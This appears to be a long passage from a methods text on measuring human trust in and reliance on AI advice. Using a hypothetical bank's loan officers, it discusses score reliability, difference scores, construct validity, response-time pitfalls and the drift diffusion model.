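Figures from Rouder, Kumar and Haaf (2023), in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations*, show how both can be true. In the 24 data sets they analyzed from tasks of this kind, one person's response times typically varied from trial to trial with a standard deviation of about 200 milliseconds, while people's true effects differed from one another by only about 25 milliseconds.

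Suppose 50 people each complete 100 trials per condition, and the average effect is 60 milliseconds. The group average then has a standard error of about 5 milliseconds, so the effect is easy to detect. But each person's score has a standard error of 28 milliseconds, as *Are There Reliable Qualitative Individual Difference in Cognition?* also calculates. This error is larger than the real differences between people, so the reliability of the scores is only 0.44.

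The paradox arises because the task slows nearly everyone by a similar amount, which makes the average effect easier to detect but individuals harder to tell apart. Krajcsi adds that the power to detect an average effect depends on the sum of true and error variance, while reliability depends on their ratio. Power and reliability are therefore mathematically independent, and researchers can't infer one from the other. Krajcsi also cautions that studies of the paradox have mostly used tasks scored by subtraction, so they may exaggerate how common it is.

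Low reliability can also make differences between separate groups harder to find. In *Clarifying the reliability paradox*, Karvelis and Diaconescu (2025) criticize several papers for suggesting otherwise. They show that the observed standardized difference equals the true one multiplied by the square root of the reliability. Suppose confident wording shortens pauses by 0.5 true standard deviations, and the pause score has a reliability of 0.33. The observed effect would be about 0.29, and the bank would need about 189 officers per group for 80% power, compared with 63 if the score were perfectly reliable.

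Krajcsi, by contrast, argues that relative reliability does not directly affect comparisons of averages. The disagreement is mostly about units. Karvelis and Diaconescu express the true effect relative to the real spread among people. If the bank instead specifies the effect in seconds, only the total spread of scores matters. Extra noise reduces power in both cases. With enough officers, an unreliable pause score can still reveal an average effect, but a null result may be as uninformative as an unchanged trust rating.

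### Why subtracting a baseline costs reliability

The length of an officer's pause depends heavily on how fast she reads and how careful she generally is. To remove these influences, the bank could subtract her average pause when the assistant agrees with her from her average pause when it disagrees. The difference is closer to what the bank wants to measure but is usually less repeatable.

Suppose each of the two averages has a variance of 1 and a reliability of 0.80, so that 0.20 of each variance is error. Suppose also that the averages correlate at 0.70 across officers, because slow readers are slow in both conditions, and that the errors are independent. Then:

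- variance of the difference = 1 + 1 − (2 × 0.70) = 0.60
- error variance of the difference = 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.40
- true variance of the difference = 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20
- reliability of the difference = 0.20 ÷ 0.60 = 0.33

The subtraction cancels most of the real variation, which the two averages share, while their errors add up. When the two conditions have equal variances and equal reliabilities, the general formula is

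reliability of the difference = (reliability − correlation) ÷ (1 − correlation)

The difference score is unreliable even though both measurements behind it are reliable. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the higher-scoring of any two officers has about a 61% chance of scoring higher again on a second, comparable set of applications, compared with 50% by chance. With a reliability of 0.80, the figure would be about 80%.

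Difference scores are not always this unreliable. If officers varied widely in how they reacted to disagreement, the two averages would correlate less strongly. At a correlation of only 0.30, the reliability of the difference would be 0.71.

Going back to raw pauses would not solve the problem. Hedge and colleagues point out that removing the baseline brings back variation that researchers wanted to exclude, which here includes reading speed.

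Scores for influence can have the same weakness, even when they involve no timing. People tend to rate a statement as truer when they have seen it before, and researchers score this "truth effect" as the difference between ratings of repeated and new statements. According to *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect*, the reliability of that score depends on how many statements each person rates. An officer's refusal rate with the assistant minus her rate without it is also a difference score. The bank could use such scores to estimate the assistant's average influence well and still not know which officers it influenced most.

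### How noise weakens correlations

To test whether the pause score predicts influence, the bank would correlate it with a criterion, such as how often each officer later accepts wrong advice. The reliabilities of the two measures determine how far error weakens the correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of score × reliability of criterion)

Suppose the true correlation is 0.50, the pause difference has a reliability of 0.33 and the criterion has a reliability of 0.80. The bank should then expect to observe a correlation of 0.50 × √(0.33 × 0.80), or about 0.26. It would need about 116 officers to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of that size, compared with about 29 for a correlation of 0.50. With 50 officers, the chance would be about 44%, so the bank could easily conclude that pauses are unrelated to influence when the real relation is fairly strong.

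Researchers can also use the formula to estimate the true correlation from the observed one. Patton's review found an average correlation of 0.15 between trust and reliance. If both measures had a reliability of 0.60, the true correlation would be 0.25. It would reach 0.50 only if both reliabilities were as low as 0.30, so noise is unlikely to fully explain why trust and reliance are so weakly correlated.

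However, the correction is unstable when reliability is low. Rouder and colleagues simulated two tasks with a true correlation of 0.80 and realistic noise. The corrected estimates ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, and about 10% were above 1, which is impossible for a correlation.

### More trials and better models

The simplest remedy is to record more decisions from each person. Raising reliability from 0.33 to 0.80 takes about eight times as many decisions, according to the Spearman-Brown formula. If the bank had timed 25 decisions per officer in each condition, it would need 200.

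For tasks like the Stroop, where trial noise is about eight times as large as the true differences between people, the formula in Rouder and colleagues' paper reduces to

reliability = trials per condition ÷ (trials per condition + 128)

This gives 0.44 for 100 trials and 0.76 for 400. In *Attentional control data collection*, Haaf, Hoffstadt and Lesche (2025) found nearly the same ratio of noise to true differences across 64 data sets with almost 10,000 participants. They advise at least 400 trials per person in each condition. Experiments with AI advice are often much shorter. Landes and colleagues, for example, gave participants six dilemmas in their first experiment, enough to compare groups but far too few to rank people by a noisy signal. The ratio of 8 to 1 may not hold for decisions that take several seconds, so researchers would need to estimate it from a pilot study.

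Adding trials to a single session may not be enough to measure a lasting trait. *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks* draws on data from more than 250 people who completed tasks over several days and concludes that stable scores may require more than one session.

Another remedy is to redesign the task so that people differ more. In *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks*, Kucina, Wells and colleagues (2023) turned the standard tasks into a video game. On a third of trials, players also had to respond to the information they would normally try to ignore, which made it harder to shut out. A flanker task and a combination of two other tasks gave reliable scores in fewer than 100 trials. Versions without the game elements that kept the second response also improved reliability.

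For comparison, Kucina and colleagues estimate that a standard task needs 420 trials in total to reach a reliability of 0.8. Their formula squares the reliability coefficient, which understates the number of trials needed. Under the usual definition, 420 trials would give a reliability of about 0.64, and reaching 0.8 would take about 950. If they used the same formula for the redesigned tasks, those would also need more than 100 trials, though still far fewer than the standard versions.

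Researchers can also analyze existing data with hierarchical models, which estimate trial noise and real differences between people at the same time. Rouder and Haaf had helped develop these models and hoped the models would recover the true correlations between tasks. In simulations with 200 people and 100 trials per condition, the models removed much of the downward bias. But they couldn't make up for the limited data, and when the true correlation was 0.2, the estimates ranged from −0.29 to 0.58. Rouder and colleagues concluded that the models are mainly useful for showing researchers how uncertain the estimates are.

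### Published figures for gaze

Gaze measures can be very reliable, but published figures vary widely, and the clearest come from outside AI research. In *Attention Allocation for Dysphoric Information in Adults with Depression Symptoms*, researchers used an eye tracker to record how long 125 adults looked at sad and neutral faces. Both measures had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.95. Cronbach's alpha measures internal consistency and is roughly the average of all possible split-half estimates.

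Even difference scores can be reliable. In one experiment in *MouseView.js*, students saw an emotional picture beside a neutral one, and the score was the difference in looking time. Split-half reliability was 0.92 for disgusting pictures and 0.73 for pleasant ones. One likely reason is that people vary a lot in how much they avoid disgusting pictures, whereas the Stroop task slows almost everyone.

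The same gaze measure can be reliable in one task and unreliable in another. *Reliability and Validity of the Utrecht Tasks for Attention in Toddlers* reports that the test-retest correlation for how often toddlers shifted their gaze was 0.85 in a task about disengaging attention and −0.07 in a task with faces. A researcher who wants to use gaze shifts as a sign of trust in a chatbot therefore can't assume that a test-retest correlation from a different task will apply.

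She cannot use a reliability estimate from a different instrument either. *MouseView.js* also tested a web-based substitute for eye tracking, in which people move a viewing window around the screen with the cursor. Its reliability was 0.94 for disgusting pictures and 0.76 for pleasant ones, about the same as the eye tracker's. These figures do not apply to webcam eye tracking, which estimates where people are looking from video of their eyes and adds errors of its own, so it needs its own reliability estimate, ideally from the same AI task.

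### Reliability in studies of trust in AI

Many studies of trust in AI measure trust only once, so they cannot show whether their measures are reliable over time (test-retest reliability). *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) found that this was true of 88 of the 128 most cited articles in the field. Reviewers may overlook reliability too. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on reliance, and their main coding categories covered metrics, procedures, interventions and participants, but not the reliability of the measures.

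Some designs also rule out a split-half estimate across trials. *How Source Attribution Visualization Shapes User Attention and Preference* tracked people's eyes as they viewed four chatbot layouts and scored gaze once per person per layout, for 92 scores in total. These data can support a comparison of the layouts, but without repeated trials, they can't show whether one person consistently looks at sources more than another does.

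Repeatability is easy to check in experiments with repeated decisions. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) measured how often each participant gave the same answer as an AI when the AI's answer was wrong or not the best. It split participants into a high and a low group by this rate, and tested whether a person's group early in the session predicted her group later on. Correlating the early and late rates directly would use more of the data, because splitting a continuous score into two groups discards information, as Karvelis and Diaconescu show. Walker and colleagues recommend checking internal consistency wherever the measure allows it, for instance with a split-half estimate. The bank could do this for pauses with its existing log file, by comparing each officer's pauses on odd-numbered decisions with her pauses on even-numbered ones.

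## What would show that a signal measures trust or influence

If an officer's pauses are repeatable, they reflect something consistent about her, but it could be her caution or reading speed rather than her trust. Which of these the pauses reflect is a question of construct validity, and psychologists disagree about what kind of evidence can settle it.

### Two accounts of construct validity

The older account comes from Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). When no single outcome is accepted as the standard for an attribute, they argued, researchers need a theory that links the attribute to other attributes and to things they can observe. Cronbach and Meehl called these links a nomological network. Each link gives a prediction, and the more predictions succeed, the better the grounds for reading the score as a measure of the attribute.

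They illustrate this with an imaginary test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. If scores also correlate with friends' ratings of tenseness and with an established anxiety scale, but not with social class or career aims, anxiety becomes the better interpretation.

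For the claim "longer gaze means less trust", a network might include the predictions that officers look longer at recommendations after watching the assistant fail, that officers who look longer override it more often, and that the length of the text makes little difference to how long they look. Researchers also have to agree on what they mean by trust. Walker and colleagues distinguish a general tendency to trust automation from the trust a person learns by using one system. A single error should change an officer's learned trust but hardly affect her general tendency. If her gaze changes after each error, that is evidence that gaze measures learned trust rather than the general tendency.

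The weakness of this account is that a loose network fits several attributes. An officer who has watched the assistant fail may become more cautious about everything, and cautious officers probably also override more, so all three predictions could come true even if gaze measured caution. According to Schimmack's *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice to test such a network, so the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown.

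Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, replace the network with two conditions. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and if variation in it causes variation in the scores. A correlation between the attribute and the scores is not enough. For example, a glaring error in a recommendation may lower an officer's trust and also make her look at it longer as she works out what went wrong. Her gaze and her trust would then change together without either affecting the other, so gaze would not measure trust.

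On this account, researchers have to study how the attribute leads to the score. For gaze, an officer with little trust might check the recommendation against the applicant's documents, looking back and forth between them, and so spend more time looking at the recommendation. Researchers could test this by removing the documents. If distrustful officers still looked at the recommendation for just as long, checking it against the documents could not explain the extra time.

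The causal condition is also lenient in that any effect of trust on gaze makes gaze a valid measure of trust, even if workload affects gaze ten times as much. A bank that wants to interpret one officer's gaze needs to know that trust affects gaze, as Borsboom and colleagues require, but it also needs the kind of negative results that Cronbach and Meehl used to rule out rival explanations.

### Reasoning backward from a signal

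Even if distrust makes people look longer, a long look may have another cause. Reasoning from a signal back to one mental cause when several could have produced it is called reverse inference. The signals discussed so far have many possible causes besides trust:

| Cause | How it can change a signal while trust stays the same |
|---|---|
| Task difficulty | A borderline application takes longer to decide, with or without advice |
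| Workload | A busy officer looks at the recommendation less, and may sweat more |
| Surprise | An unexpected recommendation holds her gaze even if she believes it |
| Reading speed | Slow readers and long sentences both lengthen the pause |
| Interest | She lingers over an unusual business plan |
| Fatigue | Her responses slow down late in the day |

In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people with more at stake took longer to decide, yet they tended to defer more to the AI when it was wrong. A researcher who read the longer decision times as distrust would have expected less deference.

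How much a signal reveals about trust depends on how often it occurs for other reasons. Suppose officers distrust 20 of every 100 recommendations, and they take a long second look at 60% of those and 30% of the rest. Then 12 long looks come from distrust and 24 from other causes, so a long look raises the probability of distrust only from 20% to 33%.

### Comparing a signal with its rivals

Researchers can check for rival causes by measuring them. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed measuring at least two attributes with at least two methods each and putting all the correlations in one table. The evidence is convergent if different methods meant to measure the same attribute agree, and discriminant if measures of different attributes do not agree strongly.

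Several methods are necessary because the method affects the scores. Campbell and Fiske cite data from 1934 in which researchers scored schoolchildren's courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive using both classmates' ratings and a word-association test. The two scores for the same trait correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16, while classmates' ratings of different traits correlated at 0.63 to 0.78, probably because classmates based all four ratings on their general impression of a child.

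Trust questionnaires may have a similar problem. In *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025), scores on a new trust scale correlated at 0.59 with how important people said generative AI was to them and at 0.44 with how often they said they used it. Since all three measures are self-reports, some of the correlation may come from how people fill in questionnaires.

The table below applies Campbell and Fiske's method to the bank, with invented numbers for 100 officers. The officers rate their trust and their workload, and an eye tracker supplies a second measure of each. The gaze score, which is supposed to indicate trust, is higher the less an officer looks at the recommendation. Pupil size, which tends to increase with mental effort, is used for workload. The figures in parentheses are reliabilities.

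| Invented correlations | Trust, rated | Workload, rated | Trust, from gaze | Workload, from pupils |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, rated | (0.85) | | | |
| Workload, rated | −0.10 | (0.85) | | |
| Trust, from gaze | 0.25 | 0.55 | (0.80) | |
| Workload, from pupils | −0.05 | 0.50 | 0.60 | (0.80) |

One of Campbell and Fiske's four requirements is that the two measures of trust correlate clearly above zero. Their correlation of 0.25 is statistically significant with 100 officers (p = 0.01), so a researcher who checked only this requirement could report that gaze "predicts trust".

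The gaze score fails the other three. It should correlate more strongly with rated trust than with rated workload, which is a different attribute measured by a different method, but the correlations are 0.25 and 0.55 respectively. It should also correlate more strongly with rated trust than with pupil size, which comes from the same eye tracker, but its correlation with pupil size is 0.60. Finally, trust and workload should be related in much the same way whichever methods are used, but they are almost unrelated in the questionnaires (−0.10) and seem closely linked in the eye-tracking data. The most likely explanation is that officers look at everything less when they are busy.

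Measurement error doesn't explain the failure, because the two questionnaires are equally reliable. The gaze score may still contain some information about trust, since its correlation with rated trust rises from 0.25 to about 0.37 when the bank controls for rated workload. But without a measure of workload, the bank would mistake its busiest officers for its most trusting ones. The extra questions take little effort. For example, *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) used a three-item scale for trust in an AI's answers and a standard workload questionnaire in the same survey.

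### The criterion dilemma

The table can't rule out that the ratings are at fault, not the gaze score. Officers may not know how much they trust the assistant, and their gaze may still reveal it. As Cronbach and Meehl point out, when two measures fail to agree as expected, the correlation alone does not show whether the first measure, the second or the theory is wrong.

This leaves researchers with a dilemma about the criterion, the outcome they check the signal against. One option is to check it against self-report. In the 2025 experiment reported in *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information*, behavioral and physiological signals used to predict trust ratings accounted for 35% of their variation. But a signal validated this way is credible because it usually matches what people report. Researchers want to rely on it when it changes and the ratings don't, and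 in that case they no longer have that reason to trust it. The simplest explanation would be that the signal was wrong.

The other option, treating disagreement as a sign that the signal detects something people can't report, is a test that random noise would pass. If the bank compared its two groups many times, assigning each officer a new random number each time, about one comparison in 20 would show a "significant" difference, usually with no matching difference in the trust ratings.

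Researchers often have only self-report to check a signal against. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), a review of research on trust in unsettling agents, counted 46 studies that used self-report alone and seven that also observed decisions or actions. In five of those seven, participants responded to hypothetical scenarios or static representations of an agent and never interacted with one.

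The history of the thermometer suggests a solution. Cronbach and Meehl note that people first accepted the expansion of mercury as a sign of heat because it roughly matched what they felt. The thermometer then proved better than touch because different observers got the same reading, samples of the same material melted at nearly the same temperature, and a theory eventually explained why mercury expands. After that, feeling cold when the thermometer read 30 degrees was no reason to doubt it.

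Researchers could similarly start with a signal that roughly agrees with self-report and later trust it over self-report when the two disagree. To justify that, they would need evidence that the signal works that doesn't depend on self-report, comparable to the melting points. The most promising source is an experiment in which researchers create the influence themselves and therefore know where it should appear.

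### An experiment that could validate a signal

The bank could run such an experiment with old loan applications, so that no applicant is affected. Officers estimate each applicant's risk of default. A randomly chosen control group works without the assistant. The other officers see the assistant's estimates, which the researchers have secretly raised for half of the applications and lowered for the rest, by 5 or 15 percentage points. The researchers randomly assign the shifts to applications separately for each officer, but give every officer the same mix. They explain the deception afterward.

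*AI Knows Best?* (2025) shows that comparing people who see an AI's suggestions with a control group without AI can detect the AI's influence. Participants judged tutoring situations, and when the AI's suggestion was wrong, those who saw it gave the wrong answer more often than the control group. The bank's design adds an influence score for each officer, which the researchers calculate by comparing her estimates with the control group's average for the same applications.

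Suppose the control group puts one applicant's risk at 20%. An officer whose assistant has exaggerated the risk says 26%, 6 points in the assistant's direction. For another applicant, the control group says 30%. The assistant has understated this risk, and the officer says 28%, 2 points in its direction. Her influence score so far is the average, 4 points. If she is more pessimistic than her colleagues, that raises the first figure and lowers the second by the same amount, so it cancels out in the average. She would need dozens of applications for a dependable score, because the result is a kind of difference score.

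Two further manipulations test whether the signal responds to difficulty or trust. The researchers vary difficulty alone by scattering the income figures across three documents for some officers and putting them on one page for others. They vary trust alone by first showing officers the assistant's record on 20 past cases, in which it gets 19 right for one group and 12 right for another. Both groups then work on the same applications with the same advice. If scattering the documents changes pauses by 0.5 standard deviations and the worse record changes them by 0.1, pauses mainly measure difficulty.

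A poor record should lower trust ratings too, which lets the researchers check the signal in a situation where self-report does show an effect. They should still analyze trust and influence separately. Landes and colleagues found that trust can fall without a detectable fall in influence, so a good measure of one could be a poor measure of the other.

Experiment-based calibration checks scores against an attribute that researchers have deliberately changed. The University of Bonn's *New Article on Experiment-Based Calibration in Psychology Published* (2025) summarizes a limitation of this method. If competing measures respond to different attributes, calibration favors the one whose attribute is most closely related to the manipulation. For example, a poor record might make officers more vigilant as well as less trusting. If it affected vigilance more, the best measure of vigilance would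 look like the best measure of trust.

Before collecting data, the researchers register exactly how they will score the signal, including when the pause starts, which pauses they will exclude and whether a longer pause means more trust or less. Three starting points, four exclusion rules and two ways of averaging would give 24 versions of the same measure. If the versions were independent and the signal were unrelated to trust, there would be a 71% chance that at least one reached significance at the 5% level. The versions overlap, so the actual chance is lower, but still well above 5%.

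The registration should also cover features of the task that limit the signal. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) recorded how long people spent on a screen with a listing and AI advice, but it made them stay for at least 20 seconds, so the recorded times can't show whether someone decided in 8 seconds or 18.

The researchers then use one set of officers to work out how the signal relates to influence, and test the resulting formula on new officers. They also test it on another task, such as reviewing fraud alerts. *Measuring cognitive variables* describes a mathematical analysis of when a measure calibrated in a simple experiment will carry over to quite different ones. The second task would help show whether pauses over loan advice meet those conditions.

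### What the signal adds to the log file

Passing these tests would show that the signal contains information about influence, but the bank's existing log of which recommendations each officer accepted may contain the same information. Incremental validity is how much a measure improves prediction when researchers add it to the measures they already have.

Suppose officers' acceptance rates correlate with their influence scores at 0.50, and shorter pauses correlate with higher influence scores at 0.30. Acceptance alone then accounts for 25% of the variation in influence. If acceptance and pauses are unrelated to each other, adding pauses raises this to 34%. But if higher acceptance and shorter pauses correlate at 0.50, adding pauses raises it only to 25.3%. Pauses would then be of almost no use to the bank, even though their correlation with influence is unchanged.

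To make this comparison fair, the bank should take the pauses and acceptance rates from one half of the applications and the influence scores from the other. Otherwise the same decisions would count as both predictor and outcome. The bank should also include a short trust rating among the existing measures, because a sensor that can't improve on a single question is hard to justify. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) set out to test whether a person's trust rating after one problem is related to her likelihood of accepting the AI's next recommendation. Detecting a gain from 25% to 27% with 80% power would take about 290 officers.

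The last check is whether the signal works equally well in different groups. In *AI Knows Best?*, when the AI's label was wrong, tutors gave the wrong answer in 66% of cases, compared with 76% for people recruited online. A signal that merely distinguished tutors from other people would seem to predict influence. Researchers should test whether the signal predicts influence within each group and compare its error rates between groups. If officers who work in their second language need two extra seconds to read each recommendation, a cutoff based on native speakers' times would misclassify many of them.

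### Whether a validated signal would be redundant

The experiment measures changed judgments directly, so the bank already knows how much the assistant influenced its officers during the experiment and learns nothing new from the pauses.

The case for the signal rests on its use after validation. In daily work, nobody knows what an officer would have decided without the assistant, but a signal that the bank has validated once could provide a continuous estimate, perhaps even before she clicks "accept". Questionnaires filled in afterward don't do this well, as *Trust in Autonomous Human--Robot Collaboration* (2026) acknowledges of its own trust scales. *Multi-Modal Machine Learning for Early Trust Prediction in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) argues that detecting trust early could help prevent overreliance when workers are tired or overloaded. However, fatigue and workload also change bodily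 responses, which makes a signal harder to interpret in those conditions.

The bank would also want warnings only about harmful influence. Raees and Papangelis cite a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and to act on the difference. By that definition, an officer who changes her mind because the assistant is right is relying on it appropriately. If wrong advice sways 50 of every 1,000 decisions, and the signal flags 70% of those and 20% of the other 950, the bank gets 35 correct warnings and 190 false ones, and officers would soon learn to ignore them.

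The bank could monitor average influence more cheaply by sending a random 5% of applications to a second officer who has no assistant and comparing the decisions each month. That would measure influence directly and without sensors, but it could not show which decisions need a second look while the officer is still making them. To justify its cost, the signal would have to identify those decisions in time, and do so better than a record of where the assistant tends to be wrong.

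## Hesitation and response time

Response time is the easiest to collect of the signals that might identify a doubtful decision, because the bank's log file already contains it. Researchers have to choose when the measured interval starts and ends, and a poor choice can create a false effect or hide a real one.

### When the clock starts

Response latency depends on when timing starts. Suppose an officer requests a recommendation from an AI assistant. The assistant's first word appears 3 seconds after the request, its last word at 8 seconds, and she clicks "accept" at 14 seconds. Her latency is 14 seconds from the request, 11 from the first word and 6 from the last. The 14 seconds include the assistant's delay, and the 11 include time when she was still waiting for text. The 6 seconds leave out any thinking she did while the text was appearing.

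*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) measured response time from two different starting points in one experiment. Its 320 participants read a table of facts about a person and predicted, for example, whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw an AI's prediction, and most also saw an explanation that appeared word by word in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Timing started when the explanation was complete for people who saw one, and when the prediction appeared for everyone else. Response times can therefore be compared among the three styles, which were of similar length, but not between people who saw an explanation and people who did not.

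Even the later start did not remove reading time from the measure. New words appeared about every 63 milliseconds on average, or roughly 960 words a minute. Most adults read about 240 words a minute, so many participants must still have been reading when the clock started. Exploratory analyses suggested that the more persuasive explanations slowed decisions, but people may only have taken longer to read them. Distrust is an unlikely cause, since explanations generally made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong.

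The bank could avoid much of this problem by showing one-word recommendations or by having officers press a key when they finish reading. It could also subtract each officer's usual reading time, but the resulting difference scores would be less reliable.

### Very long pauses

A response time can't be less than zero, but an interruption such as a phone call can stretch it to several minutes. Response times therefore have a long tail of high values, and a few of these can raise the mean sharply. Pauses of 2, 3, 3, 4 and 28 seconds have a mean of 8 seconds and a median of 3. Averaging their logarithms and converting back gives 4.6 seconds. On a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2 to 3 seconds counts as much as a rise from 4 to 6, because both are increases of 50%.

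Researchers also delete extreme pauses. Marusich and colleagues dropped any decision that took more than three standard deviations longer than the participant's average, which removed 2.3% of decisions. This rule can fail when there are few decisions, because long pauses raise the cutoff. If a participant makes 18 decisions in 4 seconds each and two others take a minute each because of phone calls, the cutoff is about 61 seconds and both interrupted decisions stay in the data.

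### How the AI's delay changes people's opinion of it

The speed of an AI system can also affect what people think of its answers. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) had 240 people complete three tasks, such as writing a slogan or advising a coworker, with help from GPT-4o. They delayed the start of every reply by 2, 9 or 20 seconds, depending on the participant's group, and then displayed the text at the same speed for everyone.

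People who waited 2 seconds for an AI's replies rated them as less thoughtful (5.76 on a 7-point scale) than people who waited 9 seconds (6.09) or 20 seconds (6.11). The 2-second group also rated the replies as less useful than the 9-second group did (6.19 versus 6.44). The same model wrote all the replies. Of the 140 participants who noticed a delay and described its effect, about 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking. Because the researchers tested seven ratings, the thoughtfulness result (p = 0.007) is more reliable than the usefulness result (p = 0.028).

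The delay had no significant effect on rated trust, or on how often people sent prompts and copied or pasted text. Other self-reports showed an effect that did not appear in the behavioral log, which is the reverse of the pattern that makes implicit measures attractive. With about 80 people per delay, though, the study could easily have missed differences smaller than about 0.45 standard deviations.

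If the bank measured response time from the request, a slow server would lengthen the officers' apparent hesitation and might also make the recommendations seem more thoughtful. The bank could then wrongly conclude that officers who hesitate more think better of the assistant, even if every officer responded equally fast once the text appeared. Starting the measurement when the text appears removes the server delay from the response time but not its effect on opinions, so the log should include the actual delay of each reply. Tan and colleagues recorded these delays and excluded 63 of the 309 people with valid logs because their typical delay was more than 20% longer than intended.

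### What a pause could mean

Even a well-measured pause has several plausible readings. They differ in what else should happen:

| Response | Reading | What else the bank should find |
|---|---|---|
| Long pause | Distrust | She overrides more often, even when the assistant is right |
| Long pause | Careful checking | She opens the documents and overrides mainly when the assistant is wrong |
| Long pause | Conflict | She pauses longer when the assistant contradicts her first answer |
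| Long pause | Hard question | Officers without the assistant take just as long |
| Fast acceptance | Trust | She slows down after seeing the assistant make a mistake |
| Fast acceptance | Indifference | She accepts absurd recommendations just as fast |

A pause can also mean different things in different situations. In *Raising the Stakes*, 52 people diagnosed an invented disease from images of virtual creatures, first alone and then with an AI's advice. In the low-stakes group, slower decisions were associated with resistance to the AI. For each extra standard deviation of decision time, the odds that participants kept a correct answer when the AI was wrong were about three times as high, and the odds that they switched from a wrong answer when the AI was right were about 40% lower.

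The high-stakes group could lose a larger bonus and read that the disease was life-threatening. The paper's estimates suggest that decision time in this group was almost unrelated to whether people resisted wrong advice. The odds ratio linking longer decision time to keeping a correct answer was 3.09 in the low-stakes group, and multiplying it by the high-stakes adjustment of 0.32 gives 0.99 for the high-stakes group. The paper instead concludes that longer deliberation in this group was increasingly associated with following wrong advice.

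The high-stakes group took longer on average but reported the same median trust as the low-stakes group (3.38 out of 5). People may think longer when more depends on the answer, so the extra time is not necessarily a sign of distrust that the questionnaire missed. The difference in time is also uncertain. The paper reports it as significant at the 5% level, but an effect of 0.44 standard deviations between groups of 24 and 28 people would ordinarily give a two-sided p-value of about 0.12.

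### The drift diffusion model

The drift diffusion model, a mathematical model used in psychology, can separate some of these causes by using choices and response times together. *Neural Substrates of the Drift-Diffusion Model in Brain Disorders* traces it to Roger Ratcliff, who extended earlier random walk models. The model treats a choice between two options as a running total of evidence. For the loan officer, the total starts between an upper boundary, "accept", and a lower boundary, "override". It drifts toward the option that the evidence favors, with some random movement, and the boundary it reaches first determines her choice.

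The model has four main parameters, which *Prior information use and response caution in perceptual decision-making* describes in similar terms:

- The drift rate (v) is the average speed at which evidence accumulates toward one option. It is high for clear cases and close to zero for borderline ones.
- The boundary separation (a) is the distance between the boundaries. A cautious officer has a wider separation because she requires more evidence before she decides.
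- The starting point is where the total begins. If it lies closer to "accept", she is biased toward accepting before she considers the case.
- The non-decision time covers everything else, such as reading the text and moving the mouse.

The latency is the decision time plus the non-decision time. If the total starts halfway between the boundaries and the random noise is set to one unit, then

mean decision time = (a ÷ 2v) × tanh(av ÷ 2)

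chance of choosing the favored option = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−av))

Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, a standard function that rises from 0 toward 1 as av grows. The table starts with one officer and slows her down in three ways:

| Case | a | v | Mean decision time | Added non-decision time | Chance of choosing the favored option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2 | 1 | 0.76 s | none | 88% |
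| Weaker evidence | 2 | 0.5 | 0.92 s | none | 73% |
| More caution | 2.27 | 1 | 0.92 s | none | 91% |
| Longer text | 2 | 1 | 0.76 s | 0.16 s | 88% |

All three changes lengthen her average latency by 0.16 seconds, so researchers can't tell from the average which one occurred, but they can tell from how often she chooses the favored option. Weaker evidence lowers that rate, more caution raises it slightly, and a longer text doesn't change it.

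Trust can affect more than one parameter. An officer who trusts the assistant might treat its recommendation as strong evidence, which raises the drift toward "accept"; require less evidence, which narrows the boundaries; or lean toward accepting from the start, which shifts the starting point. Suppose her starting point moves from the middle to 65% of the way up, with a = 2. This bias speeds up her decisions when the evidence favors the recommendation (v = 1), cutting her mean decision time from 0.76 to 0.59 seconds. When the evidence contradicts the recommendation (v = −1), the bias slows her down, raising the mean from 0.76 to 0.83 seconds, and she accepts 23% of these recommendations instead of 12%.

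Researchers applied a related model to automation well before chatbots. *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task* (2024) describes Gao and Lee's 2006 work on people controlling a pasteurization process, in which reliance after a fault depended on trust and self-confidence together. The drift diffusion model suits quick decisions best. It may poorly describe an officer who reads a recommendation, looks up the applicant's income and rereads the text, because it represents all these steps as a single running total of evidence.

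### Fast choices and strong preferences

The model implies that decisions take longest when the options are closely matched. With a = 2, the mean decision time rises toward 1 second as the drift rate approaches zero. Researchers who overlook this can make a reverse inference, concluding from a choice's speed that it was automatic when it was only easy.

Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, demonstrated the mistake with choices about money. In one experiment, 25 people chose 70 times between an option that gave them more and one that gave someone else more. Selfish choices took 2,822 milliseconds on average and generous ones 3,100 (p = 0.04), so selfishness looked like the intuitive response.

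Participants chose selfishly 64% of the time, which suggests that the selfish option was often clearly more attractive to them. The researchers used each participant's choices to estimate how much he or she valued money for the other person, and used that estimate to calculate how strongly the participant preferred one option in each trial. Once they controlled for strength of preference, selfish and generous choices did not differ significantly in speed (p = 0.38).

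The choice of which trials to analyze can create a difference in response times. In one study, 41 people chose between $25 now and a larger sum later, and the two kinds of choice took about equally long (1,169 and 1,229 milliseconds, p = 0.15). When the researchers kept only the 140 of 216 trials in which $25 now was relatively attractive, choices of the immediate money were significantly faster (1,152 against 1,257 milliseconds, p = 0.03).

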